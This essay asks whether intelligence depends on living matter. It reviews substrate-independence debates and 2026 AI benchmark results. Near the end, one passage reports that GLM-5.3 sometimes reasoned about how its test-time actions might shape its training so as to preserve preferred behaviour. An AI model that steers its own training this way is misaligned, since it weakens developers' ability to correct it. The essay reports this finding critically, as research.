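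Even a definition of intelligence that includes physical efficiency need not favour living matter. Fagan (2026), in *Toward a Physical Theory of Intelligence*, treats intelligence as the goal-directed work a system achieves per unit of information it irreversibly processes. The theory builds on Landauer's principle that erasing information always requires a minimum amount of energy, about 3 × 10<sup>−21</sup> joules per bit at room temperature. If two systems do the same useful work and one irreversibly processes half as much information, that one is twice as intelligent by this measure.

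The same laws apply whether the system stores information in the chemistry of a cell or in electric charge on a chip, and Fagan calls the framework "substrate-neutral". On this account, intelligence is thoroughly physical, as Carrico insisted it must be, but a system doesn't have to be alive to be intelligent.

### Equivalence takes time

Kelly's best point is about speed. Singularitarians, he says, rely on the universality of computers to conclude that a computer could do whatever a brain does. But universality assumes unlimited memory and time, which no real machine has, so very different machines that are equivalent in theory will not be equivalent in practice. Kelly infers that only something very like human tissue could think very much as humans do.

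Whether an emulation's speed matters depends on the task. An emulation that ran a thousand times slower than the brain it copies would need about seventeen minutes to produce one second of speech, which would make conversation impossible. It would need nineteen years to produce a proof that took the original person a week, but the proof would be just as good. Thagard points out that an animal too slow to recognise a predator will not survive, but mathematical problems usually have no such deadline.

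How the delay grows also matters. If computers doubled in speed ten times, they would make up a factor of about a thousand. But for some problems, each addition multiplies the time required, so a computer could take many times the present age of the universe to solve a fairly modest example. A classical simulation of neurons is not obviously one of these problems, since the work grows roughly with the number of parts and connections. It could still be too slow to be practical if the parts had to be individual molecules, which is why Cao's argument about chemistry makes Kelly's point more serious for emulation.

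Trained software doesn't have to go through the brain's steps, and for many tasks it is faster. Thagard notes that chips perform trillions of operations a second, while neurons commonly fire around a hundred times a second. Brains compensate by having billions of neurons active at once. A program that reached the same answers by a shorter route could be faster than a person, as a pocket calculator is at long division.

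Kelly expects machines to think, but in ways that are alien to us, and he regards this difference as their main asset.

### Arguments that concern only consciousness

Some recent arguments against substrate independence apply to experience and not to the ability to solve problems. One is the biological computationalism of Borjan Milinković and Jaan Aru. As Chandaria and colleagues explain, engineers build a digital computer in separate layers, so a programmer can ignore the transistors. Milinković and Aru argue that a brain has no such separation. Continuous changes and discrete events influence each other, activity at every scale from ion channels to the whole brain is closely coupled, and the body's limited energy supply shapes the whole process. They suggest that consciousness may need this kind of computation, though a material other than carbon might also support it if it had the same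 features.

*Artificial Intelligence as an Opportunity for the Science of Consciousness* (2025) objects that Milinković and Aru haven't fully established why these features should be part of what consciousness is. The features might only be part of how animals happen to produce it. The objection is stronger for intelligence, since Deep Blue had cleanly separated layers and still beat Kasparov. Someone could argue that general intelligence, unlike chess, needs scales that can't be separated, but that further claim would need support from tasks at which layered systems fail.

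Godfrey-Smith's positive theory is also about experience. He draws on experiments in which fruit flies saw two objects flickering at different rates. The flicker of whichever object a fly attended to showed up in its brain activity. Flies normally prefer the larger object, but when the researchers activated a reward circuit to make the smaller one more attractive, the flies tended to attend to that one, and a faster rhythm in their brains synchronised with its flicker. Godfrey-Smith conjectures that felt experience depends on such large-scale rhythms together with signals between individual neurons. A computer would need different hardware to have such rhythms, though it might not have to be alive. The experiments connect the rhythms with attention, which helps animals solve problems, but they don't rule out other mechanisms with the same function.

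In *Life as Plasmas*, Hinrichs, Albarracin and colleagues (2026) list what a physical system needs to be a candidate for life or consciousness. It must, for example, keep using energy to hold itself together. Clouds of charged dust in an ionised gas meet the physical conditions on their list, although they are not alive, while a population of self-copying computer programs fails the test of physical closure. The dust cannot plan a journey or check a proof, so meeting these conditions is not a measure of intelligence.

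Alexander Pruss (2025), in *Octopuses, aliens, squirrels and AI*, uses the same distinction to argue for dualism. He thinks that octopuses, squirrels and any technologically advanced aliens are conscious, but that language models are not. A materialist who agrees that all those creatures are conscious needs a functionalism broad enough to cover very different bodies. But Pruss thinks current language models probably have more sophisticated general intelligence than squirrels, so a functionalism that broad would imply that the models are conscious too. He prefers the hypothesis that all intellectually sophisticated living things, and nothing else, have souls.

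A materialist can reply that general intelligence was the wrong function to compare, because squirrels may have some other function relevant to consciousness that language models lack, such as regulating a body. Pruss's premise is more useful to the Singularitarian than his conclusion, because he grants that software without a living body can be more intelligent than an animal, even though he reserves consciousness for living things.

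## Could software have the dynamics of an organism after all?

Most people in this dispute assume that software lacks the dynamics of a living organism, and they argue about whether this matters. Kurzweil never quite accepted that software has to lack these dynamics. Researchers have since watched self-copying programs arise in computers, and one of them thinks that life has always been a form of computation.

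### Denton's wholes and Kurzweil's machines

Kurzweil's debate with several critics at a 1998 technology conference grew into a book, *Are We Spiritual Machines?* (2002). Its publisher, the Discovery Institute, is best known for promoting intelligent design, the view that living things show the work of a designer. *Rediscovering Life*, a Nature Institute essay addressed to the movement's theorists, calls one of the Discovery Institute's websites the movement's "home page". The publisher has an obvious interest in the idea that no machine can match a living thing, but that doesn't make the idea false. Nicholson (2013), writing in a mainstream journal of the philosophy of biology, also rejects the comparison between organisms and machines in *Organisms ≠ Machines*. His main reason, like Mossio and Bich's, is that an organism has purposes of its own.

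In the book's chapter on organisms, the biologist Michael Denton argued that an organism's parts shape one another as the whole forms, unlike the parts of an engine, which have their shapes before anyone assembles them. Organisms also copy themselves, which machines did not do at the time. He inferred that there are no good grounds to expect the special abilities of living things, including intelligence, to appear in machines.

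One of Denton's examples was protein folding. Each stretch of a protein's chain bends in response to forces from all the others, so nobody can work out the final shape one piece at a time. Dembski, another contributor, cites it in *The Primacy of the First Person* as a case of properties that nobody can reduce "in some neat modular way".

Kurzweil agreed that biology uses remarkable principles of design, but replied that engineers can use them too and had already begun to. One of his examples was the evolutionary algorithm. An engineer generates some random designs, scores each in a simulation, discards the worst, and mixes and slightly alters the best to make the next generation. After many rounds, the designs can be very good but hard to understand. NASA engineers used this method to design an antenna that flew on small satellites in 2006. It looks like a bent paper clip, and no single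 bend has a separate function.

The antenna is a good answer to Denton's claim that machines are always made of independent parts. But a person at NASA still had to shape the wire, and the antenna could not have restored its own shape if something had knocked it. Evolutionary algorithms imitate how species arose, but not how an individual organism keeps itself going, which is what Denton and most later critics care about. Kurzweil could reasonably reply that he only needs to imitate evolution to get intelligent machines, but he would then be conceding that those machines would not maintain themselves as organisms do.

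He was bolder in ISCID's *Live Moderated Chat* (2002), the transcript of an online discussion of the book, where he said that nonbiological systems can emulate anything in biological ones and that there is "no clear boundary between biology and non-biology". He also argued that the brain's design must be fairly compact. The human genome holds about 800 million bytes, which he thought routine compression would shrink to about 24 million, with roughly half of those describing the brain. The rest of the brain's detail, he said, comes from partly random wiring and a lifetime of learning. This argument leaves out the cell that has to read the genome, and the genome can be short because the cell already has the machinery to carry out its instructions.

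Work on protein folding has undermined the claim that holistic processes are beyond software. In 2003, a year after the book came out, David Baker's laboratory designed a protein with a shape unknown in nature, made it, and found that it folded as planned. In 2020 DeepMind's program AlphaFold predicted the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as laboratory measurements. DeepMind trained it on well over a hundred thousand known structures. It handles the interdependence that Denton described by considering the whole chain at once, repeatedly revising its estimate of how each amino acid lies in relation to every other. Baker and two of AlphaFold's developers shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

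Denton could still correctly object that AlphaFold had to learn from proteins that nature had already folded, and that it predicts the final shape without following the steps by which a chain gets there. A predicted enzyme also doesn't speed up any reaction. These limits matter little to what software can work out, but a great deal to whether it can do what a cell does.

### Ray's alien intelligence

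Ray, a zoologist who had bred digital creatures, made a different criticism in *Kurzweil's Turing Fallacy*, his chapter of the same book. He argued that copying brains into silicon is the least imaginative way to make an AI, and compared it to early cinema, when people filmed stage plays. Computers are also a new medium, and Ray thought an intelligence suited to them would be nothing like ours.

Ray asks us to imagine robots who have never come across carbon-based life. One of them brings a flask of methane, ammonia, hydrogen, water and a few minerals, and asks whether anyone could build a computer from it. The robot engineers might suggest tiny molecular switches. They would never think of neurons, which are enormous compared with the molecules in the flask, let alone of brains that need blood, digestion and other creatures to eat. Evolution found that solution because no preconceptions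 guided it. Ray thinks people who look at a computer and think of brains are likewise limited by the kind of life they know.

Ray was also scathing about the details of Kurzweil's plan. Kurzweil had written that engineers need only copy the brain "connection by connection, synapse by synapse", without understanding all of it, and elsewhere that they would have to understand how it handles information. Ray replied that a metal copy of a serotonin molecule would not do what serotonin does. Engineers would have to work out what each part contributes and then invent something in the new medium that contributes the same. He doubted that this was possible because the same parts of the brain both keep it alive and process information, a point Cao later worked out in detail. A neuron's membrane, for example, both holds the cell together and carries its signals. This is a sound objection to copying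 the brain's anatomy, but a weaker one to software emulation, which calculates what serotonin does and doesn't need a metal version of it.

Ray suggested setting up wildlife reserves for digital organisms, where programs would run on spare computing time and evolve without anyone specifying what they should be good at. People could then look for useful ones, as their ancestors found wheat and chickens. Ray had already evolved programs in Tierra, an experiment he began around 1990. He wrote an "ancestor", a program of 80 instructions that could only copy itself, and released it into the memory of a simulated computer. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) describes how the programs competed for processor time and memory, mutated, and diversified into forms that included parasites. The best-known parasites were only 45 instructions long. They had lost their copying code and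 ran their neighbours' instead. Some of the hosts later became resistant to them.

Nobody designed the parasites, and Ray did not reward parasitism, so Tierra is good evidence that evolution can happen in software. But Ray knew that it gave little reason to think such evolution leads to intelligence. He wrote that digital organisms had never had more than a few thousand bits of genetic information, and that nobody could tell whether digital evolution would come close to organic evolution or fall ten orders of magnitude short. Kurzweil puts the human genome at 6 billion bits, about a million times as much information as Ray's organisms carried.

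Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist and pioneer of virtual reality, raised a related doubt in 2000, when he argued that evolution has always been slow. Kurzweil replied in *One Half an Argument* (Edge, 2001) that evolution speeds up, because each stage brings more powerful methods for producing the next. The first steps of life took billions of years, while the main body plans took only tens of millions. This fairly describes the fossil record. But Tierra has since run on far faster computers without producing anything like a body plan, so starting an evolutionary process is not enough to make it speed up.

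### Self-copying programs that nobody wrote

Ray had to write his ancestor by hand. Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024), in *Computational Life*, tried to find out whether self-copying programs would appear if nobody supplied one. They used a family of tiny programming languages that they call BFF. A program is a string of 64 bytes. Of the 256 possible values of a byte, only ten are commands, such as "move the writing position left" or "copy a byte from here to there". The experiment went like this:

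1. Fill a "soup" with 131,072 strings of random bytes.
2. Pick two strings at random and join them end to end.
3. Run the result as one program. Since the commands act on the same bytes that contain the program, it can rewrite itself and its neighbour.
4. Separate the two halves and put them back.
5. Repeat with other pairs, occasionally changing a byte at random.

The strings are not scored or rewarded, and at first hardly anything happens. Then, in some runs, a string appears that copies itself over whatever it meets, and its descendants soon fill the soup. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues detected these takeovers by compressing the soup, because a soup full of copies compresses far better than random bytes. One such string was a short loop that wrote itself backwards into its neighbour. It was a palindrome, so the backwards copy worked just as well.

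Copiers took over in 40% of 1,000 runs within about 16,000 rounds. Switching off the random changes made little difference. When the researchers stopped the runs after 128 rounds, copiers had taken over in only 3 of 1,000, so they were seldom present from the start. The researchers concluded that copiers arise mostly because programs keep meeting and rewriting one another, which seems a little like chemistry.

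Two years later some of the same researchers withdrew much of that conclusion. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), in *BFF*, built a detector that recognises a single copier before it takes over. It runs a candidate against random neighbours five times in a row, repeats this in nine trials, and checks whether at least 48 of the 64 bytes are preserved consistently. This let them compare the soup with a search that just generates random strings and tests each one.

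| Source of the programs | Average number tested before the first self-copier |
|---|---|
| Strings that meet and rewrite one another | 5,000,000 |
| Random strings, every byte value equally likely | 29,000,000 |
| Random strings, with bytes in the proportions that the soup writes before a takeover | 1,700,000 |
| Random strings, about half of the bytes commands | 450,000 |
| The same, with the value 64 counted among the commands | 94,000 |

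The value 64 helps because the neighbour begins 64 bytes along, so a program containing that number can easily start writing in the right place. With a sensible choice of bytes, random generation produces a copier in about a fiftieth of the attempts that the soup needs. Random strings that never interact can't take over, so interaction explains why copiers spread, but the soup isn't especially good at producing them.

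Luck also explains the exceptions fairly well. In a version of the language Forth, a single byte can copy itself, and copiers took over nearly every run within 1,000 rounds. In SUBLEQ, a language with only one instruction, the shortest copier Agüera y Arcas and colleagues managed to write was 60 bytes long, and no copier ever appeared by itself. None appeared in a variant with a 25-byte copier, either. When the researchers put a copier into either soup by hand, it often took over.

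These programs copy themselves, but they maintain themselves much less than a cell does. A byte in the soup doesn't wear out. If the researchers switch off random changes, it stays the same until something overwrites it or the power goes off. *Evolving Symbiosis, from Barricelli's Legacy to Collective Intelligence* (2026) also points out that BFF has a fixed interpreter, the software that reads and carries out the commands. No program in the soup has to build or repair this interpreter, whereas a cell has to make the ribosomes that read its genes.

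Cells don't make the laws of chemistry either, so the interpreter could be seen as the soup's version of those laws, but I think this comparison would be more convincing if the interpreter did less. One BFF command copies a byte exactly, whereas a cell needs many proteins to copy a piece of DNA, and it had to make each of them. The mathematician John von Neumann came closer to the cell with cellular automata, grids of squares that all follow one simple rule. He designed a pattern of squares that contains the equipment to build a copy of itself.

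The self-copying programs also did not become clever by becoming lifelike. In Avida, a system similar to Tierra, programs did learn to carry out logical operations, but the researchers rewarded them for it with extra running time. Another writer for The New Atlantis made fun of a 2003 article in *Nature* for describing such programs as organisms that "compete for energy" and have a "computational metabolism". McDermott's complaint about wishful names applies here, because calling the "energy" running time removes the suggestion of a metabolism without changing how the programs evolved.

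### Was life a computation all along?

Agüera y Arcas (2025), in an essay for the Long Now Foundation, argues that critics have the relation between life and computers backwards. He starts from von Neumann, who worked out in the 1940s that a thing that builds copies of itself would need a tape of instructions, a constructor that follows the tape to assemble parts, and a way of copying the tape. The tape must also include instructions for building the constructor. Biologists later found that DNA serves as the tape and ribosomes do much of the constructor's job. Agüera y Arcas regards the constructor as a universal Turing machine with a body, and concludes that life is "inherently computational".

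The comparison with von Neumann's design is helpful, but the critics are mostly asking about the "with a body" part. A Turing machine produces marks on a tape, whereas a constructor has to collect physical parts and join them into another constructor. Even if everything alive computes, it doesn't follow that everything that computes is alive or could do the constructor's work.

Agüera y Arcas adds that biological functions are multiply realizable even within one body. Our cells make the energy molecule ATP one way when they have oxygen and another way when they run short of it, as a sprinter's muscles do. He says the difference doesn't matter to the rest of the body as long as it gets its ATP and not too much toxic waste. But a molecule of glucose yields about thirty molecules of ATP with oxygen and only two without, so the sprinter soon has to stop. The two mechanisms share a function, but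 the difference between them soon limits what the body can do.

His boldest claim is that technology is part of life. A cochlear implant can't grow, heal or reproduce, but a kidney can't reproduce by itself either, and both belong to a larger system that keeps making more of them. Antikythera's *Evolutionary Transition*, a chapter of his book *What Is Intelligence?* (2025), treats AI as a major transition in evolution, comparable to the one in which single cells began to live together as animals and plants. In this transition, people and machines form a partnership in which neither could easily do without the other. City dwellers already depend on electronics so heavily that a great many would die if a weapon destroyed the electronics.

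If Agüera y Arcas is right, software is already part of a living system, and Carrico can't object that it is outside life. Software helps to run the power stations and chip factories it depends on, so the whole system might have something like closure of constraints. But by the same reasoning, a parking meter would be part of life too. A kidney is also alive in a way that an implant isn't, because its cells make and replace their own enzymes. And the system that keeps itself going here is an industrial civilisation full of people, so a critic could reasonably reply that Agüera y Arcas has described an intelligence with the dynamics of an organism, but one in which most of the organisms are human.

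### Rosen's loop

Robert Rosen thought that no computer could even model an organism properly. In *Life Itself* (1991) he argued from the circular dependence that Hofmeyr later matched to real molecules. Rosen's diagram of it uses three functions:

- *f* is metabolism. It turns food *a* into products *b*, so *f*(*a*) = *b*.
- Φ is repair. It uses those products to replace the metabolic machinery as it wears out, so Φ(*b*) = *f*.
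- β is what Rosen called replication. It uses the metabolic machinery to replace the repair machinery, so β(*f*) = Φ.

Something must also make β. If a further function makes it, then something has to make that function too, and so on forever. Rosen stopped the regress by showing that, under certain mathematical conditions, the product *b* can act as β. Everything that makes something in the organism then comes from within it, and only the food comes from outside.

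Rosen held that a machine or program can always be divided into parts that one can describe separately and then put together. An organism's functions can't be divided this way, because they form a loop in which each function comes from another. He concluded that an organism isn't a machine and has features that no program can capture.

Matteo Mossio, Giuseppe Longo and John Stewart replied in 2009 by writing the loop down in the lambda calculus, a notation for functions from the 1930s that can express exactly what a Turing machine can compute. A function in this notation can take any function as its input, including itself. For every function *F* there is also some *X* such that *X* = *F*(*X*), so a definition that refers back to itself is ordinary. A simpler case is the quine, a program that prints its own code. A quine contains one piece of text and uses it twice, once as instructions and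 once as something to copy, so it doesn't have to contain a copy of itself, which would contain another copy, and so on. Von Neumann's constructor uses its tape in the same two ways.

So an organism's circular organisation doesn't make it uncomputable. One could program a crude version of Hofmeyr's cell in an afternoon, with three numbers for the enzymes, the internal fluid and the transporters. Each number falls a little at every step, and the other two replenish it. Setting the transporters to zero makes the enzymes and internal fluid decline too, much as they would in a poisoned cell.

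Mossio, Longo and Stewart suggested that there may be more to being alive than this kind of closure, and that a richer definition might bring real obstacles to computation. Even if it does, a critic of AI would still have to show that intelligence needs the part that can't be computed. Rosen's argument doesn't show this, because it is about life.

My three numbers don't keep anything alive, and the program didn't make the computer it runs on. Someone could also object on these grounds, but that is the objection that a simulation isn't the real thing, and it has nothing to do with whether a program can capture the loop.

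### The storm and the sum

The philosopher John Searle made this objection famous. In a passage Agüera y Arcas quotes, Searle says nobody supposes that a computer simulation of a storm "will leave us all wet", and asks why anyone would suppose that simulated mental processes are actually mental. In his best-known argument, he imagines a man who knows no Chinese, alone in a room with a rulebook. People pass him questions in Chinese, and by following the rules for manipulating the characters, he passes out sensible answers without understanding a word. Searle says a computer is in the man's position, so running a program can't be enough for understanding.

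Searle used a chess version of his Chinese room argument against Kurzweil in a 1999 review for The New York Review of Books. The man in the room manipulates symbols that, unknown to him, stand for positions on a chessboard. He wins without thinking about chess, and Searle said Deep Blue did too. Kurzweil replied there that Searle had ignored his main thesis. Computing power isn't enough by itself, he wrote, but engineers are learning how to organise it by studying the brain. In the 2002 book he added that Searle's argument would count against people too, since neurons only pass chemicals around and don't understand anything either.

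That's a good answer to anyone who thinks that a system can't understand unless its parts do. It doesn't show that the computer understands, and Searle could respond with his view that brains have causal powers that programs lack. Lanier had similar doubts about computers and consciousness. In his reply on Edge, Kurzweil repeated the roboticist Rodney Brooks's description of Lanier as "a closet Searlean" and said that Lanier and Searle both assume their conclusion. The criticism is partly fair, but Kurzweil also assumes that a computer would be as conscious as the brain it copied.

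The chess room supports Searle's claim about understanding more than it supports a claim about intelligence. If the man's moves are good enough, his opponent really is checkmated and really has lost the prize money. Chandaria and colleagues made the same point about arithmetic with their simulated calculator, which really adds. The sum differs from the storm because we want different things from them. We want only the right number from a sum, however it was produced, but a farmer whose crops are dying wants water from a storm, which even a perfect description of rain can't provide.

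Most uses of intelligence are like arithmetic, in that simulating them produces the real result. A simulated navigator can find the actual shortest route to Leeds. Likewise, a simulation can produce a real diagnosis, joke or plan. Some intelligent activities, such as tying a shoelace, also need muscles, so the simulation would have to control a robot. The robot's hands would supply the force, but the program would still determine where the lace goes.

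Simulating metabolism does not produce metabolism, just as simulating a storm does not make anything wet. Metabolism keeps a particular body alive, and a simulated meal cannot nourish that body. Kurzweil was therefore too quick to suggest that emulating a biological system gives a machine the same characteristics.

Even by Searle's distinction, though, software can really do some of what living things do. When one of Ray's programs copies itself, the memory afterwards really does contain two copies. Selection among the copies is real too, as it is among computer viruses. Large computer networks also do a sort of real maintenance, restarting failed programs and replacing damaged data from spare copies. So software can actually reproduce, evolve and repair its own code, not merely simulate doing so. It can't produce its own hardware unless it controls factories or robots, and then the system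 that maintains itself includes those machines as well as the software.

### A worm and a fly

Emulating a simple organism is the most direct way to find out how much of an organism a computer has to include. The obvious candidate is *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a worm about a millimetre long. The adult hermaphrodite has 302 neurons, and biologists published a nearly complete map of their connections in 1986. Volunteers and scientists in the OpenWorm project have been trying to build the worm in software since 2011.

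It has proved surprisingly hard. The map shows which neurons connect, but it doesn't show how strong each connection is, and it doesn't always show whether a connection excites or inhibits. In 2023 Francesco Randi, Andrew Leifer and colleagues stimulated the worm's neurons one at a time and recorded how the others responded. The responses often differed from what one would expect from the map, partly because some neurons release chemicals that reach cells they aren't connected to. Ray had warned about such signals in 2002, and Cao has since made them central to her case. In 2024 a team in Beijing published a model that combines 136 of the worm's neurons with a simulated body, which wriggles through simulated fluid towards food.

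In 2024 a large collaboration published a map of the wiring of an adult fruit fly's brain, with about 140,000 neurons and more than 50 million connections. Philip Shiu and colleagues turned the map into a working model by treating every neuron as the same simple unit, which adds up its inputs and fires when they reach a threshold. When they switched on the model's sugar-sensing neurons, activity spread to the neurons that make a fly stick out its proboscis to feed. Most of the model's predictions that they tested on living flies were right.

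I think this result should encourage Singularitarians more than the worm should discourage them. The model has no metabolism or hormones, and its neurons never change, yet it still identifies the cells that matter for feeding. A critic can reply that feeding is a very simple behaviour and that the human brain has about 600,000 times as many neurons as the fly's. The critic can add that the model leaves out the chemical signals from the body that change how the fly's brain reacts to food, and that make a starved fly respond to much weaker sugar than one that has just eaten. To make the simulated fly act hungry, a modeller would have to add something about the state of its body. A single number that rose between meals might be enough to start with, although the simulated fly could not starve, however high the number rose.

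## What do the AI systems of 2026 show?

None of the leading AI systems of 2026 has a metabolism, and all of them run on computers that people build and repair. If intelligence depends on the dynamics of a living organism, there should be some intellectual work these systems can't do, however well their makers train them.

### From fluid flow to freelance work

In September 2026, AI agents, which are language models that plan and act on their own, solved one of the most famous problems in mathematics. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and mathematicians wanted to know whether a smooth flow in three dimensions can "blow up", or reach infinite speed in a finite time. According to Quanta Magazine, about 10,000 agents running on an unreleased OpenAI model showed that it can. This was one of the Millennium Prize Problems, and the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million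 dollars for each of them in 2000. The official version lists four statements, A to D, and proving any one settles the problem. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* explains that the agents proved C and D, which allow a smooth outside force to act on the fluid.

According to OpenAI figures quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, the agents had the proof about 88 hours after the first of them started. By then they had sent 2.7 million messages and produced about 130 billion tokens (the word fragments that language models write in), or roughly 13 million per agent. A released model, GPT-6 Astra, then took 17 hours to put the proof into Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The agents also worked on other problems, and Willison calculated that all their output would have cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public prices. The Navier–Stokes work accounts for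 about $6.5 million of that.

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures their progress by "time horizon". As Fox explains in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, researchers record how long human experts take to complete tasks, then estimate how a model's chance of success changes with task length. The time horizon is the length at which that chance reaches a chosen level, usually 50%. Suppose a model completes nine in ten of the tasks that take an expert two hours, half of those that take 27 hours, and hardly any that take a month. Its 50% time horizon is 27 hours, even if the model finishes the 27-hour tasks in one hour.

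The tasks behind the original figures mostly took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), so METR needed longer ones. In November 2026, METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* that public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The figure had been about one hour in March 2025, on easier tasks. METR found that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

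The Remote Labor Index covers a wider range of work. Agents attempt real projects that clients had paid freelancers to do, and the score is how often human judges find the agent's work at least as good as the freelancer's. The figures below come from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*.

| System | Projects done to a professional standard |
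|---|---|
| Best agent at the launch of the index, October 2025 | 2.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra | about 21% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026 | 41.3% |

Part of the rise comes from better scaffolding, the software around a model that gives it tools and keeps track of its work. The best system still falls short on more than half of the projects.

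*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) tests whether models can choose good experiments. Each of its eight tasks is an open-ended problem in AI research. The model designs an experiment, a separate coding agent runs it and reports the result, and the model decides what to try next, until its computing or time allowance runs out. Every model uses the same coding agent, so programming skill doesn't affect the comparison. Sherburn recruited 24 human experts and used the best expert attempt at each task as the standard.

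The score is the amount of computing the best expert needs to reach a certain result, divided by the amount a model needs. If the expert needs 23 hours and the model needs 10, the model scores 2.3. Claude Opus 5.5 got that score, the highest of 20 models, though with only eight tasks the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37. How fast the leading models are improving depends a great deal on the measure. On this one, they have doubled their efficiency about every three months since December 2025, but measured by the quality of their final results, they doubled only about every fifteen months, with no sign of speeding up.

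### Sand, and six of Jaeger's marks

In 2013 Dale Carrico compared expecting superintelligence from faster chips to expecting it from a growing pile of sand. The forecast he was mocking has not come true, since nobody has built a system that surpasses people at everything. But his comparison implied that the whole approach was hopeless. If it were, AI systems would not have gone from completing 2.5% of a set of freelance projects to 41.3% in thirteen months. His narrower point, that speed alone isn't enough, has held up better. TasteVal gives a model a higher score for using less computing, and newer models do better on it because they choose their experiments better.

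Johannes Jaeger predicted more specifically that algorithms could manage three of his seven marks of general intelligence, namely reasoning, solving well-defined problems and some kinds of learning, but not the other four. The Navier–Stokes proof falls under the first two, since it is a long chain of inferences towards an exactly stated conclusion. Jaeger had already allowed that algorithms might produce such results, so evidence against him would have to come from a less clearly defined problem.

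Learning is the third mark. Jaeger thought algorithms could learn only what someone could state explicitly. The TasteVal results suggest this was too strict, since nobody has written down rules for getting from a disappointing experiment to a better one. But language models usually keep the same connection strengths while they work, so whatever they learn during a task has to go into their notes. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) describes an agent that built a simple iPhone app and published it in the App Store. It needed help once, because it forgot where it had stored some credentials.

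Some good evidence supports Jaeger's view on common sense. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) gave agents the records leading up to each of 20 real decisions by laboratories working on drugs and genomics, and asked for the next step. The two best systems, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the grading criteria. They interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. Their responses to a one-sentence hint showed that they already had the necessary knowledge. Failing to notice that a known fact matters is very close to the weakness Jaeger described. However, the criteria depend on what the laboratory actually decided, so an agent would have lost marks for a different but equally sensible choice.

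*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports the most careful test of AI in ambiguous and ill-defined situations. The team gave agents the central questions of two research papers that were not yet public, so the agents could not look up the answers. One question was about the structure of the "personas" that language models adopt and how far people can control them. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on running its model, and access to powerful computers for its experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the agents' papers. On a scale from 1 to 6, they gave one a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections.

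The agents did all the engineering without human help, and turned a vague question into hypotheses much like the ones the human researchers had started with. But they tested these hypotheses on small, hand-picked datasets and abandoned them too soon. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both papers also ran onto a tenth page when the limit was nine, which suggests the agents had little common sense.

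The same experiment is also evidence about whether AI systems can create new representations, which Jaeger thought algorithms couldn't do because they have only one frame of reference. Both agents abandoned their most ambitious aims within ten hours, and neither fundamentally changed its approach afterwards. When reviewers criticised the research design, the agents added caveats to their claims instead of rethinking it. The Navier–Stokes agents may have done better at finding a new way to see a problem, but their result isn't conclusive because much of the approach may have come from people.

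The main runs used Claude Opus 4.8, and a repeat on one of the questions used GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed in much the same ways. Both models are now out of date. Opus 4.8 scored 8.3% on the Remote Labor Index, about a fifth of Fable 5.2's score, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the test with stronger models. So far, their experiment shows that Jaeger was right about the agents of mid-2026. But he claimed that no algorithm could do these things, and the steep rise in Remote Labor Index scores is some evidence against that stronger claim. Freelance projects often leave the client's wishes partly unstated, and if algorithms couldn't cope with that, better training should have made little difference.

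### Choosing a goal and keeping it

Most of these tests barely involve the remaining mark, setting one's own goals. TasteVal gives the model its research problem. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI's staff chose Navier–Stokes after hearing rumours that two Millennium problems had been solved.

Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, asked 19 models to choose their own questions and propose studies of American politics. Graders compared each proposal with a condensed version of a paper by Jim Snyder, a leading political scientist, without knowing which was which. Almost all the new models from January 2026 onwards beat Snyder's papers on research design, whereas GPT-4 had done so only 9% of the time. But the graders mostly thought his questions would teach us more. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in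 *TASTE*, found a similar weakness in judging other people's ideas. When Claude Fable 5 was shown pairs of proposals for AI safety research and had to pick the better one, it agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and the researchers were estimated to agree with one another 77% of the time.

In Hall and Myers's study, the human graders did not consistently agree about which questions were good. Hall and Myers wonder whether people value a research question partly because a human asked it. If they do, the graders' preference would keep a model's questions from ever fully matching the ratings of human ones. Picking a good question on request also differs from having a goal of one's own.

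Researchers at Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, came across something closer to that while reading transcripts of standard tests of GLM-5.3, a language model from the Chinese company Z.ai. *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026) reports that the model occasionally reasoned that its developers might train on its output, so a bad action now could make similar actions more likely later. Sometimes it considered what kind of agent it wanted to be in future and took that into account. Nobody had asked it to do this, and the tests where it did so didn't mention training.

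A bacterium can't consider which goals to have, so in one respect GLM-5.3 comes closer to meeting Jaeger's standard than the organisms he derived it from. But its reasoning doesn't show that it has goals grounded in survival. It seemed to be protecting a way of behaving. A bacterium that stopped swimming towards food would die, but if training changed the behaviour GLM-5.3 seemed to be protecting, the same computers would run the altered network just as well.

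The model also appeared to think that the goals it was protecting were the ones its developers wanted, so they came from outside, as Jaeger says an algorithm's goals always do. Højmark and Newman's best guess is that the habit came from reinforcement learning, in which a model is rewarded for successful attempts and can learn to think at length about how its trainers will score it. That would explain the behaviour without assuming that the model cares about continuing to exist.

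People also protect goals that have nothing to do with survival. Someone who refused a harmless pill because it would make them cruel would be defending their values even though their life was not in danger. GLM-5.3 doesn't have the sort of goal that critics ask for, but its behaviour suggests that a system can treat its future goals as worth preserving without having a life to preserve. Højmark and Newman see this as a danger, because a model with bad goals could protect those goals in the same way.

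### Second-hand ability

A critic can accept all of these results and reply that the ability behind them comes from living people, since language models learn from an enormous record of what people have written. Perhaps their success shows only that this record preserves much of the intelligence of the people who wrote it.

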